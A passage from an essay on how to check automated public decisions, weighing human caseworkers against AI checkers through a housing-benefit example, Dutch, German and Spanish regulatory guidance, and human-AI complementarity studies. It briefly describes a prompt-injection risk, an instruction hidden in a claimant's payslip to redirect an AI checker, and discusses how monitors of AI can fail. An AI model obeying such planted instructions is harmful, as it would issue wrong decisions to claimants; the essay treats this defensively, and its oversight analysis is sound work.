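His main worry is that human review can help the person who asks for it and still make the whole system worse. In a shorter essay for the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low but correct grades. If flawed human reviewers raise those grades, the appeals add errors. The same could happen at the council, where 20 wrong refusals remain after the AI check. Suppose ten of those claimants ask for human review, as do 190 whom the council correctly refused. If the caseworker corrects six of the ten but wrongly reverses ten of the 190, the number of wrong decisions rises from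 20 to 24.

A simple count gives every error the same weight, however. The caseworker in this example has replaced six wrong refusals with ten wrong payments. Anyone who thinks that losing a home is at least twice as bad as an undeserved payment would still want her to hear the appeals. Huq is right that undeserved payments have a cost, because the money could have gone to someone who needed it. How to weigh the two is a value judgement, which we can't make from accuracy figures alone.

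A case much like the tenant's best illustrates Huq's proposal. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. It is usually used to argue for human review, and Huq admits its force. But Taylor was lucky to meet that person, and the next person with the same problem might not be so lucky. A right to a well-calibrated system would oblige the authority to find and repair the faulty check for everyone, including people who never complain. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a similar point by the computer scientist Reuben Binns: appeals favour people with the resources to make them, and nobody appeals against a mistake that benefits them.

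The proposal has a gap, though, because good calibration is a property of a system over many cases. Even though the system is excellent, the claimants behind the 20 remaining wrong refusals still can't pay the rent, and they need a way to reopen their cases. Another AI system could provide one if the only question is whether a payment was a loan, but not if the claimant wants an exception or a person to talk to.

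The public's preferences may also change. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that people who now want a human may in time ask for AI. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact may come to seem old-fashioned. This change would weaken the argument that people need a human reviewer in order to be heard. It would matter much less for answerability, because an organisation still needs someone who can explain and correct its decisions, whatever claimants prefer.

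### In every case, on request, or somewhere in the institution

None of the four arguments shows that a caseworker must read every refusal like the tenant's. The argument from discretion comes closest, and it requires a human whenever the decision itself is a moral judgement, such as how severely to punish someone. It doesn't require one for a refusal that depends on adding up income, at least when the claimant can ask for an exception. The dignity argument based on a person's standing would also require a human every time, but it is the least persuasive of the arguments for ordinary benefit decisions.

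The need for a hearing justifies providing a human reviewer *on request*. So does dignity, if it consists in being able to influence the decision, and so do hardship exceptions, because the claimant usually knows about a hardship such as a funeral before anyone else does. The request has to be easy to make, or the people who most need a human will be the ones who give up. A direct telephone number at the top of the refusal letter would help more than a form on the council's website.

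The institution must have a human somewhere to answer for decisions and question the rules, with real control over the system and the power to reopen any case. She need not hear the tenant herself, but she should learn what claimants say at hearings, because complaints about family loans may be the first sign of a fault that affects many other claimants.

The choice also affects how well the caseworker can do her job. At 96 seconds each, 2,000 refusals take her about 53 hours. If one claimant in ten asks to speak to her and the AI checker handles the rest, she can give each of those 200 people 16 minutes in the same total time. That is long enough to ask the tenant about her brother's payment and listen to the answer. Claimants would lose this if the council dismissed her because the AI checker worked well, but they would lose little if the council only stopped sending her every file.

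## Matching the check to the decision

The council could let its caseworker hear the claimants who ask for her and leave the other files to an AI checker. Most people would think it callous to dismiss an employee that way, yet nobody expects a hearing over a duplicate invoice. The *graduated argument* turns this intuition into a claim about who must do the checking:

- Checks cost time, and they can themselves go wrong.
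- Decisions differ in what a check has to achieve.
- Therefore the checker that a decision requires should depend on the nature of the decision, its significance and the role the AI plays in it.

It is easy to underestimate how much work checking takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading every change to a program, working out what it should do and running the tests takes far more work than clicking "approve", although the two can look alike afterwards. An organisation that demands a human check on everything will probably get people clicking "approve" without a proper review. Checks can also add errors, so Gaube and colleagues want oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

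The purpose of a check depends on the decision. An accountant only wants to know whether the council has already paid an invoice. A dismissed employee may want someone to answer for the dismissal. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that even perfect self-verification would establish correctness but not accountability.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these two premises. It also requires that someone with no stake in the answer can tell what kind of decision this is before checking it, and with less effort than checking it would take. Most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

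The argument also doesn't establish that review by another AI system is ever enough. Someone could accept all of it and still want a human to review every decision, spending five minutes on a small one and a day on a large one.

### Where others draw the line

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches three arrangements to the level of risk that a system's decisions pose: a human in command (who controls whether and how the organisation uses the system), a human in the loop and a human on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar scale and notes that each setting has benefits and drawbacks. Its loosest setting is a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

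*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) bases the choice of check on whether anyone can verify the output. If software can check every output against a specification, people can do most of their work beforehand, when they write the specification, because the remaining danger is that the specification doesn't match what they wanted. If people can check only samples, they use their judgement to choose the samples and establish the right answers. Long, open-ended tasks with irreversible consequences need human checkpoints along the way, a check before each serious irreversible step, and automatic safeguards where events move too fast for a person.

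*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, lists five properties that limit how far an organisation may automate an action: how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is, whether an independent test exists, and whether an adversary can manipulate the inputs. According to the paper, reversibility matters most because it "converts an error into a cost".

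British data protection law sets a single threshold for its rules on automated decisions. They apply only if a decision is both significant and solely automated, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Automated decision-making*.

### The Dutch authority's advice and consultation

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has come closest to an official account of all three factors, though in separate documents. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (October 2024) answers a question from the state secretary for taxation. Dutch law lifts the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions for public bodies, unless the decision rests on profiling. The legislators had in mind decisions where the rules leave so little room for judgment that a human adds nothing, such as awarding child benefit or adjusting a student grant when a parent's income changes.

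In the authority's example, software that picks out everyone above a certain amount because large amounts tend to go with errors is profiling, since it applies a general assumption to an individual. If it picks out the same people because a statutory rate starts at that amount, it is only applying the law to an established fact. The tenant's refusal involved both, because the system applied a statutory income limit but guessed which payments were income.

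*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation document on the design of human review, asks whether the algorithm's role is "decisive, supporting, or controlling" and at what point in the process the human comes in. An algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" leaves the teacher to check a finished conclusion, while one that supplies several pieces of data lets her draw her own. The document also asks how the time for each assessment relates to the nature of the decision, and notes in a footnote that a decision with less far-reaching consequences may need less time.

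This is a limited form of grading, because the consultation varies how much time and room the human gets but does not include the option of giving the job to another AI system. Its purpose is to help organisations keep decisions out of Article 22, and only human involvement can do that. The child benefit example therefore supports the graduated argument's conclusion about machines better than the consultation does.

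Respondents disagreed, according to the authority's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Some thought reviewers should never receive a finished decision from an algorithm. Others feared that organisations would shift responsibility for mistakes caused by much broader choices onto individual reviewers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wanted all intervention to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable".

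The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the authority tells organisations to monitor, among other things, how often reviewers override the algorithm. Many respondents had asked what counts as a "decision" and when one significantly affects somebody, but the guidance doesn't answer either question, according to the press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

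### Nature: what would settle a disagreement?

If the factors are to do any work, a council has to be able to apply them without a philosophical debate. For the nature of a decision, it can imagine two competent people who disagree about the result, and ask:

- Could they find out who is right, by a calculation, a document or a telephone call?
- Is that evidence already in the file?
- Could the result follow the rules and still be wrong?

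If the council could find out whether a decision was right, and the evidence is in the file, an AI checker can in principle do the job, and the council can measure how well it does. If evidence is missing, the checker, human or AI, needs a way to obtain it. The Dutch advice requires manual selection whenever the public body may hold relevant information that its software can't take into account. If a decision could follow the rules correctly and still be wrong, somebody needs discretion to depart from them.

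One decision can contain parts of each kind. The tenant's payments are in her file, the evidence about the loan is not, and whether to make an exception for hardship is a matter of judgement. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) divides the checking of AI-produced research results similarly. A researcher first states the claims and the conditions for accepting them, software then runs the checks, and the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts. A council that labels all benefit refusals "rule-based" overlooks the parts that depend on judgement or on evidence outside the file.

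The boundary between what an algorithm can assess and what needs a person also shifts as models improve. The Dutch consultation gives a minimum number of years' experience as something an algorithm can assess, and the quality of writing in a cover letter as something that generally needs a person. Language models can now assess prose quite well, but two recruiters may still disagree about what good writing is for this job, and they can't settle that by consulting a document.

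### Significance: what if the decision is wrong?

Three questions cover severity, reversibility and spread:

- What could the person lose, and how soon?
- Could someone put it right completely, and would they do so in time?
- How many people does this kind of decision affect, and how often does it affect the same person?

It is easy to overlook whether a correction would come in time. The council can pay the tenant her arrears after a successful appeal, but it can't give her back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. The Dutch advice has a workable test. Public bodies there may skip asking people for their views on many financial decisions if an objection or appeal can fully undo the harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens infers that the software must pick out surprising or relatively large sums that are due soon and could, given a person's income and savings, force them into irreversible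 steps. That person must then have a chance to respond.

According to the same advice, having to send in more information or undergo a routine check does not normally affect a person significantly. Effects that last, spread to other contexts or keep recurring are usually significant, and a higher risk of serious consequences can be too.

Officials differ on whether a decision that benefits the person counts as significant. In the British rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse. The Dutch authority reads Article 22 as covering favourable decisions too, because the person is subject to an automated process either way. Under the British wording, a checker that can only cancel wrong decisions against people would rarely make a significant decision itself.

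### Role: what happens if no human does anything?

An AI system can inform, sort, recommend, decide or act. Software labels are a poor guide to which of these it does, so it is better to ask what would happen if no humans were there to act on its output.

| Role | In the council | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Lists the tenant's payments | Nothing happens |
| Sort | Chooses which files a caseworker opens | The other files keep their default outcome |
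| Recommend | Proposes a refusal | Nothing happens until someone signs |
| Decide | Issues a refusal | The refusal stands |
| Act | Stops a payment | The money doesn't arrive |

*Sorting* is a difficult case because the answer depends on what happens by default to the cases no one reviews. The Dutch tax office's software selects some income tax returns for an official to examine and issues automatic assessments for the rest. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts this without special legislation. Taxpayers who aren't selected are assessed on the figures they declared or on facts the office already holds, and the others face consequences only after someone who understands the selection rule has looked at their return. The authority's advice has had critics, and two state secretaries, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), answered parliamentary questions about an article discussing it.

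Even if the reasoning in the tax case is sound, it would not apply to a council that used system (b) to choose which *refusals* a caseworker sees, because claimants whose refusals the software did not select would stay refused.

### Four decisions

*Rejecting a duplicate invoice.* The council's accounts system rejects an invoice because it matches one already paid. Ordinary software can compare the supplier, order, date and amount. It will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a supplier makes two identical deliveries in a week, but the supplier will notice the missing money and complain, and the council can then pay, so no person needs to review each rejection. The factors conflict only when the supplier is a sole trader who can't pay her rent without the £8,000, because the council can still correct the mistake but the delay could harm her. Approvals need closer checking than rejections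 here, since a fraudster seeking a second payment will alter the invoice number to make the copy look new.

*Removing a social-media post.* Some removals have a checkable answer, such as an exact copy of an image that a court has banned. Deciding whether a joke is harassment takes judgement, which favours a human. But platforms have an enormous number of posts to check, and a call for violence tonight leaves no time for careful review. The Dutch consultation cites research on moderators who had a few seconds for each flagged item and seemed to be there partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. A person reviewing at that speed adds cost but little judgement. It makes more sense for a separate AI system to check the removal and for a person with enough time to handle any complaint. If the post is a candidate's and the election is two days away, restoring it after a complaint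 would be too late, so a person should review it before the platform removes it.

*Refusing housing benefit.* The rules settle most refusals, which favours an AI checker, but the harm can be severe and the decisive fact may be missing from the file. An independent AI checker could suffice for the first review if it has passed a test on errors the decider has actually made and can ask claimants about unexplained payments. Any claimant should be able to reach a caseworker. The claim form can include a question about whether the landlord has already served notice, and if so, the caseworker should see the case before the refusal goes out. Without a good result on that test, the council has no basis for relying on the checker, and a person has to read the files.

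*Dismissing an employee.* Software can check whether an employee arrived late 12 times. Whether that justifies dismissing someone with a sick child and nine good years behind her is a separate question. Losing a job is a severe harm, and reinstatement a year later rarely restores the job as it was. Expense is also a weak argument against human review here, because an employer dismisses few people compared with the number of posts a platform removes. A manager with authority and time should hear the employee's side and make the decision, even if the AI only recommended dismissal.

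| Decision | Least check that would suffice | Why | Where the factors conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a duplicate invoice | Automatic comparison with payment records, audits of a sample, a contact for the supplier | Checkable and easy to undo; suppliers notice errors | Late payment could ruin a small supplier |
| Removing a post | A separate AI check; a person decides complaints | Too many and too urgent for careful review beforehand | Judgement favours a person, speed a machine; topical posts lose their value while they wait |
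| Refusing housing benefit | A tested, independent AI check that can ask for evidence; a caseworker on request, and beforehand if eviction is near | Rules settle most cases, but facts may be missing | The rules favour a machine, the severity a person |
| Dismissing an employee | A manager who hears the employee and decides | Judgement, severe harm, few cases | Very little; only the underlying facts suit a machine |

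The table concerns what would be adequate, and some of the laws that reserve decisions to humans demand more.

### Small decisions add up

Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and 1% of the removals are mistakes. Each mistake is minor, so matching the check to the stakes of each decision means checking removals lightly, and users lose 10,000 legitimate posts a day.

Having a person review every removal would be a poor remedy, because someone who sees one post at a time can't see the pattern. A random sample of 2,000 removals would contain about 20 of the mistakes, which is enough to reveal a problem of this size. So the platform should assess the system's total effect as well as individual removals, and have human auditors review the samples. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that the right answers can change while the inputs look the same, as when a harmless word becomes an insult,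 so the auditors need to judge fresh cases themselves.

Small decisions can also add up for one person, and checking a sample of all decisions won't show that. The Amsterdam court of appeal dealt with this in 2023 in cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the judgments, it mattered that successive automated decisions each affected a driver's income. The authority has the same worry about a taxpayer whom software selects every year because it selected her once. Software can easily count the decisions about each person, so a driver's third deduction in a month can go to a human reviewer even if the first didn't.

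### The deployer grades its own decisions

An organisation that saves money by choosing a lighter check has an incentive to classify its decisions as simple and harmless. Wilson and colleagues describe how a regulation that excluded systems with a human role gave companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations*, many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment findings had called their tools decision-support, which shows the same effect, whether or not it was deliberate.

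Public bodies have these problems too. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged in a policy response that the data protection authority had three serious concerns about its selection tools: the office might be unable to show that its criteria were objective and lawful, it did not regularly investigate possible discrimination, and people did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or the office could not yet demonstrate that they did.

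This objection is a reason to distrust organisations more than a reason to reject grading. The British employers misjudged their tools under a rule with a single threshold, so a simpler rule does not remove the temptation. It helps to put the burden of proof on the deployer. The deployer writes down its answers before it uses the system, and if it can't support them, the stricter check applies. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did something similar when it urged the tax office to submit a plan for testing its tools by 1 December 2025.

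Affected people could also help, if they knew enough. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which a person could ask for the weight of each factor in her case and for intermediate steps such as scores. But the guidelines cover only fully automated decisions, so an employer that wrongly calls its tool decision-support would also conclude that it owes nobody this explanation. Somebody outside the organisation still has to inspect the grading, and a regulator without the staff to do so should not expect organisations to grade very honestly.

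### Significance may appear only after a careful look

The council can't tell from a form that an address field is empty because a woman is hiding from a violent partner. The Dutch consultation mentions protected addresses as a case where an algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion from missing data. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues more generally that good oversight depends on people's ability to notice moments that call for restraint or reflection, as well as on a system's formal risk level. If noticing those moments requires the careful review that grading decisions was supposed to save, the argument for graduated checks is seriously weakened.

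This sorting is difficult even for experts who aren't deciding a real person's claim. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classified software tools that AI agents use by how far their effects can be reversed. A reviewer then rated 148 of the tools. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft ratings, while 67 judged the effects harder to reverse and six judged them easier. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether a possible failure should count. The study can't establish which ratings were right, because the reviewer was a coauthor and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. But it suggests that first impressions of reversibility are unstable and may be too optimistic.

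The council can reduce the problem by judging the significance of each type of decision rather than each file. The Dutch authority asks whether a type of decision could affect people significantly, whatever happened in a particular case. Under that approach, every refusal of housing benefit counts as significant from the start, so nobody has to spot the tenant's hardship first. The drawback is that some trivial cases get a heavy check.

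That still leaves kinds of decision that are harmless for nearly everyone but harmful to a few. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Someone was denied food because of identity matching, which looks like a routine technical step, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. No grading scheme will anticipate every case like this. The person at the counter usually knows at once how a refusal will harm her, so she needs a way to report the harm and have her case moved to a human, whether or not the software accepts her objection.

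### A recommendation becomes a decision when nobody disagrees

If an official signs every refusal the system proposes, the system is making the decisions, even if they are formally the official's. The SCHUFA judgment suggests this, and the Dutch government, in a letter published by parliament (the Staten-Generaal), interprets the judgment as applying even if a human makes the final decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission took a related position in draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under those guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

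The council should judge a reviewer's role by what the reviewer does, and the override rate is a good place to start. If the system gets 2% of 5,000 recommendations wrong, a perfect reviewer would overturn 100. A reviewer who overturns three has missed at least 97 errors, and the council should treat the system as the decision-maker. But a low override rate doesn't necessarily mean poor review if the system is nearly always right, and a reviewer who overturns 100 recommendations may have overturned the wrong ones.

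The Dutch consultation therefore suggests tests that don't depend on the rate alone, such as planting errors, having reviewers judge some cases first, or adding randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select. If reviewers fail, the organisation has to repair the review or move the system up a grade and give it the check that a decider needs. The classification can't be permanent, since people who disagree with a new system at first may stop within months.

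### A fixed rule is easier to enforce

A rule that "the check must suit the decision" invites a long argument with the company's lawyers, whereas an inspector can apply the rule that "a human being must suspend the account" by asking who suspended it and when. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation reasonably wanted clearer definitions and practical examples, and the authority itself admits that significance is difficult to define because it varies from case to case. The AI Act's demand for "commensurate" oversight, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, also gives an inspector little to measure.

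Fixed rules are also easier to satisfy without meaningful review. A company can give an inspector the name of a reviewer, but finding out whether that person considered the decision takes the same kind of inquiry as a graded rule does. Fixed rules also still require classification, because someone must determine whether the company "suspended" the driver or merely stopped offering him work.

Fixed rules and graded checks can work together if legislators set a minimum check for named decisions and let organisations only add to it. For housing benefit, the minimum might be a tested check before any refusal and a caseworker for anyone who asks. The council could add further checks for claimants close to eviction, but it could not exempt refusals it considered simple. How much a fixed rule should demand depends largely on how many decisions it covers. Requiring a human to review every dismissal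 wastes little time, even on obvious cases, because dismissals are rare. If the same rule applied to every removed post, moderators would have only a few seconds for each one.

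## AI checkers with people behind them

A council that uses a tested AI checker on every housing benefit decision still has to decide which files its caseworkers read. They could read the files the checker flags, a random sample of the rest, the files of claimants who appeal, or every file, with the checker's help.

German tax offices already combine several of these. German law has provided for fully automated tax assessments since January 2017, according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) notes that this frees staff for unusual returns. The Fiscal Code sets minimum conditions for the software that sorts the returns. According to the English text in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, last updated in 2021, officials must review the returns that the software picks out and a "sufficient number"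 chosen at random. They must also be able to select returns themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the software does its job. The Code doesn't specify how many returns are sufficient.

### Reading 875 files instead of 10,000

Suppose the council's system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 500 of them wrong. System (b) catches 80% of the wrong decisions, which is 400, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 correct ones, which is 475. Caseworkers then read 875 files instead of 10,000, and 100 errors pass unflagged.

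Nearly half of the flagged files contain an error, compared with one in 20 of all files. That should help the caseworkers catch errors, since people tend to miss what they rarely see. They could also spend 18 minutes on each flagged file in the time it takes to review all 10,000 files at 96 seconds each, about 267 hours.

Only 100 errors remain if the caseworkers correct every error in the files they read, which is unlikely. The table shows how many remain if they catch 40%, 60% or 80% of those errors.

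| Arrangement | Files read | Time per file | Errors left at 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 10,000 | 96 seconds | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| People read flagged files | 875 | 18 minutes | 340 | 260 | 180 |
| Flagged files and a 5% sample of the rest | 1,331 | 12 minutes | 338 | 257 | 176 |

If caseworkers catch the same share of the errors they see either way, reading everything leaves the fewest errors, because under (b) they never see a fifth of them. Flagging does better only if it raises their catch rate by more than a quarter, say from 40% to over 50%. Eighteen minutes a file might well be enough to do that. But a council that buys (b) to save money will be tempted to keep the 96 seconds a file and cut the hours from 267 to 23. The caseworkers then lose the extra time, which is most of what should make them better at finding errors.

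### What a random sample can find

The 5% sample in the last row contains 456 of the 9,125 unflagged files. The council should expect to find about five errors in it. Correcting them leaves about 95 errors in place, so the audit fixes only a small share of them.

Its main use is to estimate how many errors get past the checker. Five errors in 456 files works out to about 100 in 9,125, but with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 230. After four months the council would have about 20 errors from 1,825 files, which would narrow the range to roughly 60 to 155 a month if neither AI system had changed.

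The estimate is only as accurate as the auditor's judgments, and she needs time to contact claimants. She also shouldn't know which files the checker passed, so the council could mix flagged files into the sample and hide the checker's verdict on each file until she has reached her own.

An audit can lead to corrections beyond the errors it finds when those errors share a cause. If three of the five errors involve family loans, the council can search the whole month's files for payments from private individuals and reopen the decisions that depended on them.

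### When the checker misses one group more often

Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 decisions concern people with irregular pay, like the tenant, and the decider gets 100 of these and 400 of the other 8,500 wrong. System (b) catches 90% of the errors in the larger group (360) but only 40% in the smaller one (40). It still catches 400 of the 500 errors overall, or 80%.

| | Irregular pay | Everyone else |
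|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Wrong before the check | 100 (6.7%) | 400 (4.7%) |
| Errors that (b) misses | 60 (4.0%) | 40 (0.5%) |

Before the check, people with irregular pay were 1.4 times as likely as others to get a wrong decision. After it, they are 8.5 times as likely if caseworkers correct every flagged error. Both groups get fewer wrong decisions, but the smaller group, people with irregular pay, accounts for 60% of the remaining errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found a similar effect in models that decline to answer when they are uncertain. Average accuracy usually improves, but the gap between groups can widen.

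The monthly sample would include about 70 unflagged files from people with irregular pay, with three errors among them on average. In about one month in five, reviewers would find no more than one of these errors, and nobody would notice a problem. The council could instead draw half of its 456 files from people with irregular pay and half from everyone else. It would then expect about ten errors in the first half and one in the second, and could weight the results by group size to estimate the total. This works only for groups the council has thought of. Caseworkers might find others if they could choose a few files for review themselves, as German law allows tax officials to do.

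### What appeals add

Appeals can reveal errors that (b) and a careful auditor might both miss, because claimants can add facts that aren't in any file. But many errors never lead to an appeal. Suppose that 60 of the 95 errors left after the audit are wrong refusals and 35 are overpayments. If a third of the people wrongly refused appeal and the caseworker decides every appeal correctly, she corrects 20 errors and 75 remain. The share of successful appeals therefore can't replace the random sample as a measure of how often the checker fails.

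The council can still learn from appeals by sending each successful one, with a note of the missing fact, to whoever tests the checker. The caseworker who hears an appeal should not count the checker's approval against the claimant, because the checker also approved every wrong decision that reaches her this way.

### Whether an AI system can tell which cases need a person

In these examples, a separate checker flags the files, but an organisation could also let an AI system make the decisions it is confident about and pass the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that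 agreed with the most common verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority view of human raters recruited online was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% limit because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

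These figures also imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. Even in an experiment where the method worked, more than half of the AI's mistakes would not be seen by a person.

Two follow-up studies found much smaller benefits or none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks that ranged from science questions to spotting deception. The best combination of human and AI answers scored 69.3%, and the AI alone scored 68.9%. The study was far too small to confirm that difference. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence didn't reliably identify those items. In the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

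*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have given a score of 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources, even the rules for choosing which source to trust that turned out best scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

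The difference from Jain's result probably depends on whether people or the AI are better at the cases passed on to people. Jain's raters beat the AI on its least confident cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people working unaided scored 28.4% on such cases, while the AI scored 37.7%. The raters in all three studies came from online pools, and a benefits caseworker may do much better on benefits files. The council can check by comparing her accuracy with the system's on the files the system would send her.

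Some evidence also favors keeping people involved. Shi and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between human groups and models (φ = 0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (φ = 0.60). A person may therefore notice more of what one AI missed than a second AI would, though nobody has found a good way to predict when.

This gives the council a reason to escalate cases based on their facts as well as the systems' confidence. A rule that escalates cases with unexplained payments would send the tenant's refusal to a caseworker however confident both systems were.

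### Evidence instead of a verdict

If people do read every file, the checker can prepare it for them, but what it shows them affects how well they judge. Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for its least confident cases. Individual raters who saw search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for those who worked unaided. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

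The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence. However, the 89.3% for unaided raters came from an earlier round, and many of the later raters had practised since then. In a final round, unaided raters had improved enough to bring the combined system to 90.3%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate.

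Shi and colleagues also tried less direct forms of help. Some raters saw three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. For others, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Groups without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who saw the three answers. Accuracy on these items fell by a similar amount with Gemini's subtasks. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole fall. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a council that measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the machine's errors.

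Dividing a case into parts can also leave out the part that matters. Xu and colleagues found that this method did not help detect deception, because the model's questions were about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A checker's questions might similarly cover only the date and amount of each payment in the tenant's file. The caseworker could answer them all correctly and still approve the refusal.

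A better screen would direct the caseworker to the evidence, as the tool for reviewing default judgments does. It would list each payment that affects the result, link it to the bank statement and mark where the file lacks evidence of its purpose. She would then record her own view before seeing either system's conclusion.

### The Spanish guide on AI agents

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a February 2026 guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), suggests that automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents, could complement human monitoring and pass unexpected behaviour to a person. It doesn't propose such agents as a substitute for people.

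The guide also recommends that organisations define in advance which actions need human approval. Its examples include high-impact decisions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and irreversible actions such as deleting data, making payments or sending communications. Taken literally, "sending communications" would cover every refusal letter, so a caseworker would have to approve all 10,000 decisions. The advice supports prior human approval at least for claimants close to eviction. A council could argue that its letters are reversible because it can withdraw them the next day, but this argument is weak if the landlord is waiting for the result.

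The guide says organisations may consider double verification "by different people" for automatic processes that greatly affect people's rights. Two AI systems would not meet that description. Having a second caseworker read all 875 flagged files would double the work, but the council could have her read only the files of the claimants with most to lose.

The AEPD also recommends a security rule that applies well to system (b). An agent should not combine three things without human supervision: reading outside material that may contain an attack, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. A checker that reads documents from claimants, has access to their bank statements and releases decisions combines all three. Someone could, for example, hide an instruction to the AI in a payslip. The council would have to screen the documents reliably, restrict what (b) can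 access, or have a person release the decisions. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for analysis.

In May 2026, the authority's president, Lorenzo Cotino, told a meeting of privacy professionals that human supervision "will inevitably have to be automated in many of its tasks" because it exceeds human capabilities. Ecija, the law firm that hosted the meeting, quotes him in *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). He also expected more human control to be necessary, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026).

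The two statements are compatible if machines search and people decide what to do about the results. Nobody can read 21 pages a minute, the AEPD's example, but a person can handle a short list of suspicious cases. The remark was part of a speech and doesn't change the guide or the law, and it doesn't specify which tasks people should keep.

### Who checks the checker?

If (b) needs checking, the council could buy a third system, (c), to check the 9,125 files that (b) passed. If (c) also caught 80% of errors, independently of (b), only 20 of the 100 errors that (b) missed would remain. But if the two systems tend to miss the same errors, (c) might catch only 30 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,025 correct decisions, or 451. Caseworkers would read 481 more files to find 30 errors, 70 errors would remain, and the council would have another system to test.

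Adding more checkers can therefore reduce errors, but each new checker also needs checking. At some point, someone has to establish the right answer by other means, such as asking the tenant's brother whether he expects the money back.

That person doesn't have to check everything. Caseworkers read the flagged files and the random sample. Each month, a senior officer could decide 50 of the flagged files again without seeing the caseworkers' conclusions. About 23 of those files would contain errors, enough to show over a few months whether the caseworkers are finding them. Once a year, an outside auditor could repeat a small part of the officer's work. Each level costs less than the one below it, so the council can afford to give the last check to a person with the time and authority to investigate properly. That person can be wrong too, and a claimant can still take the decision to a tribunal.

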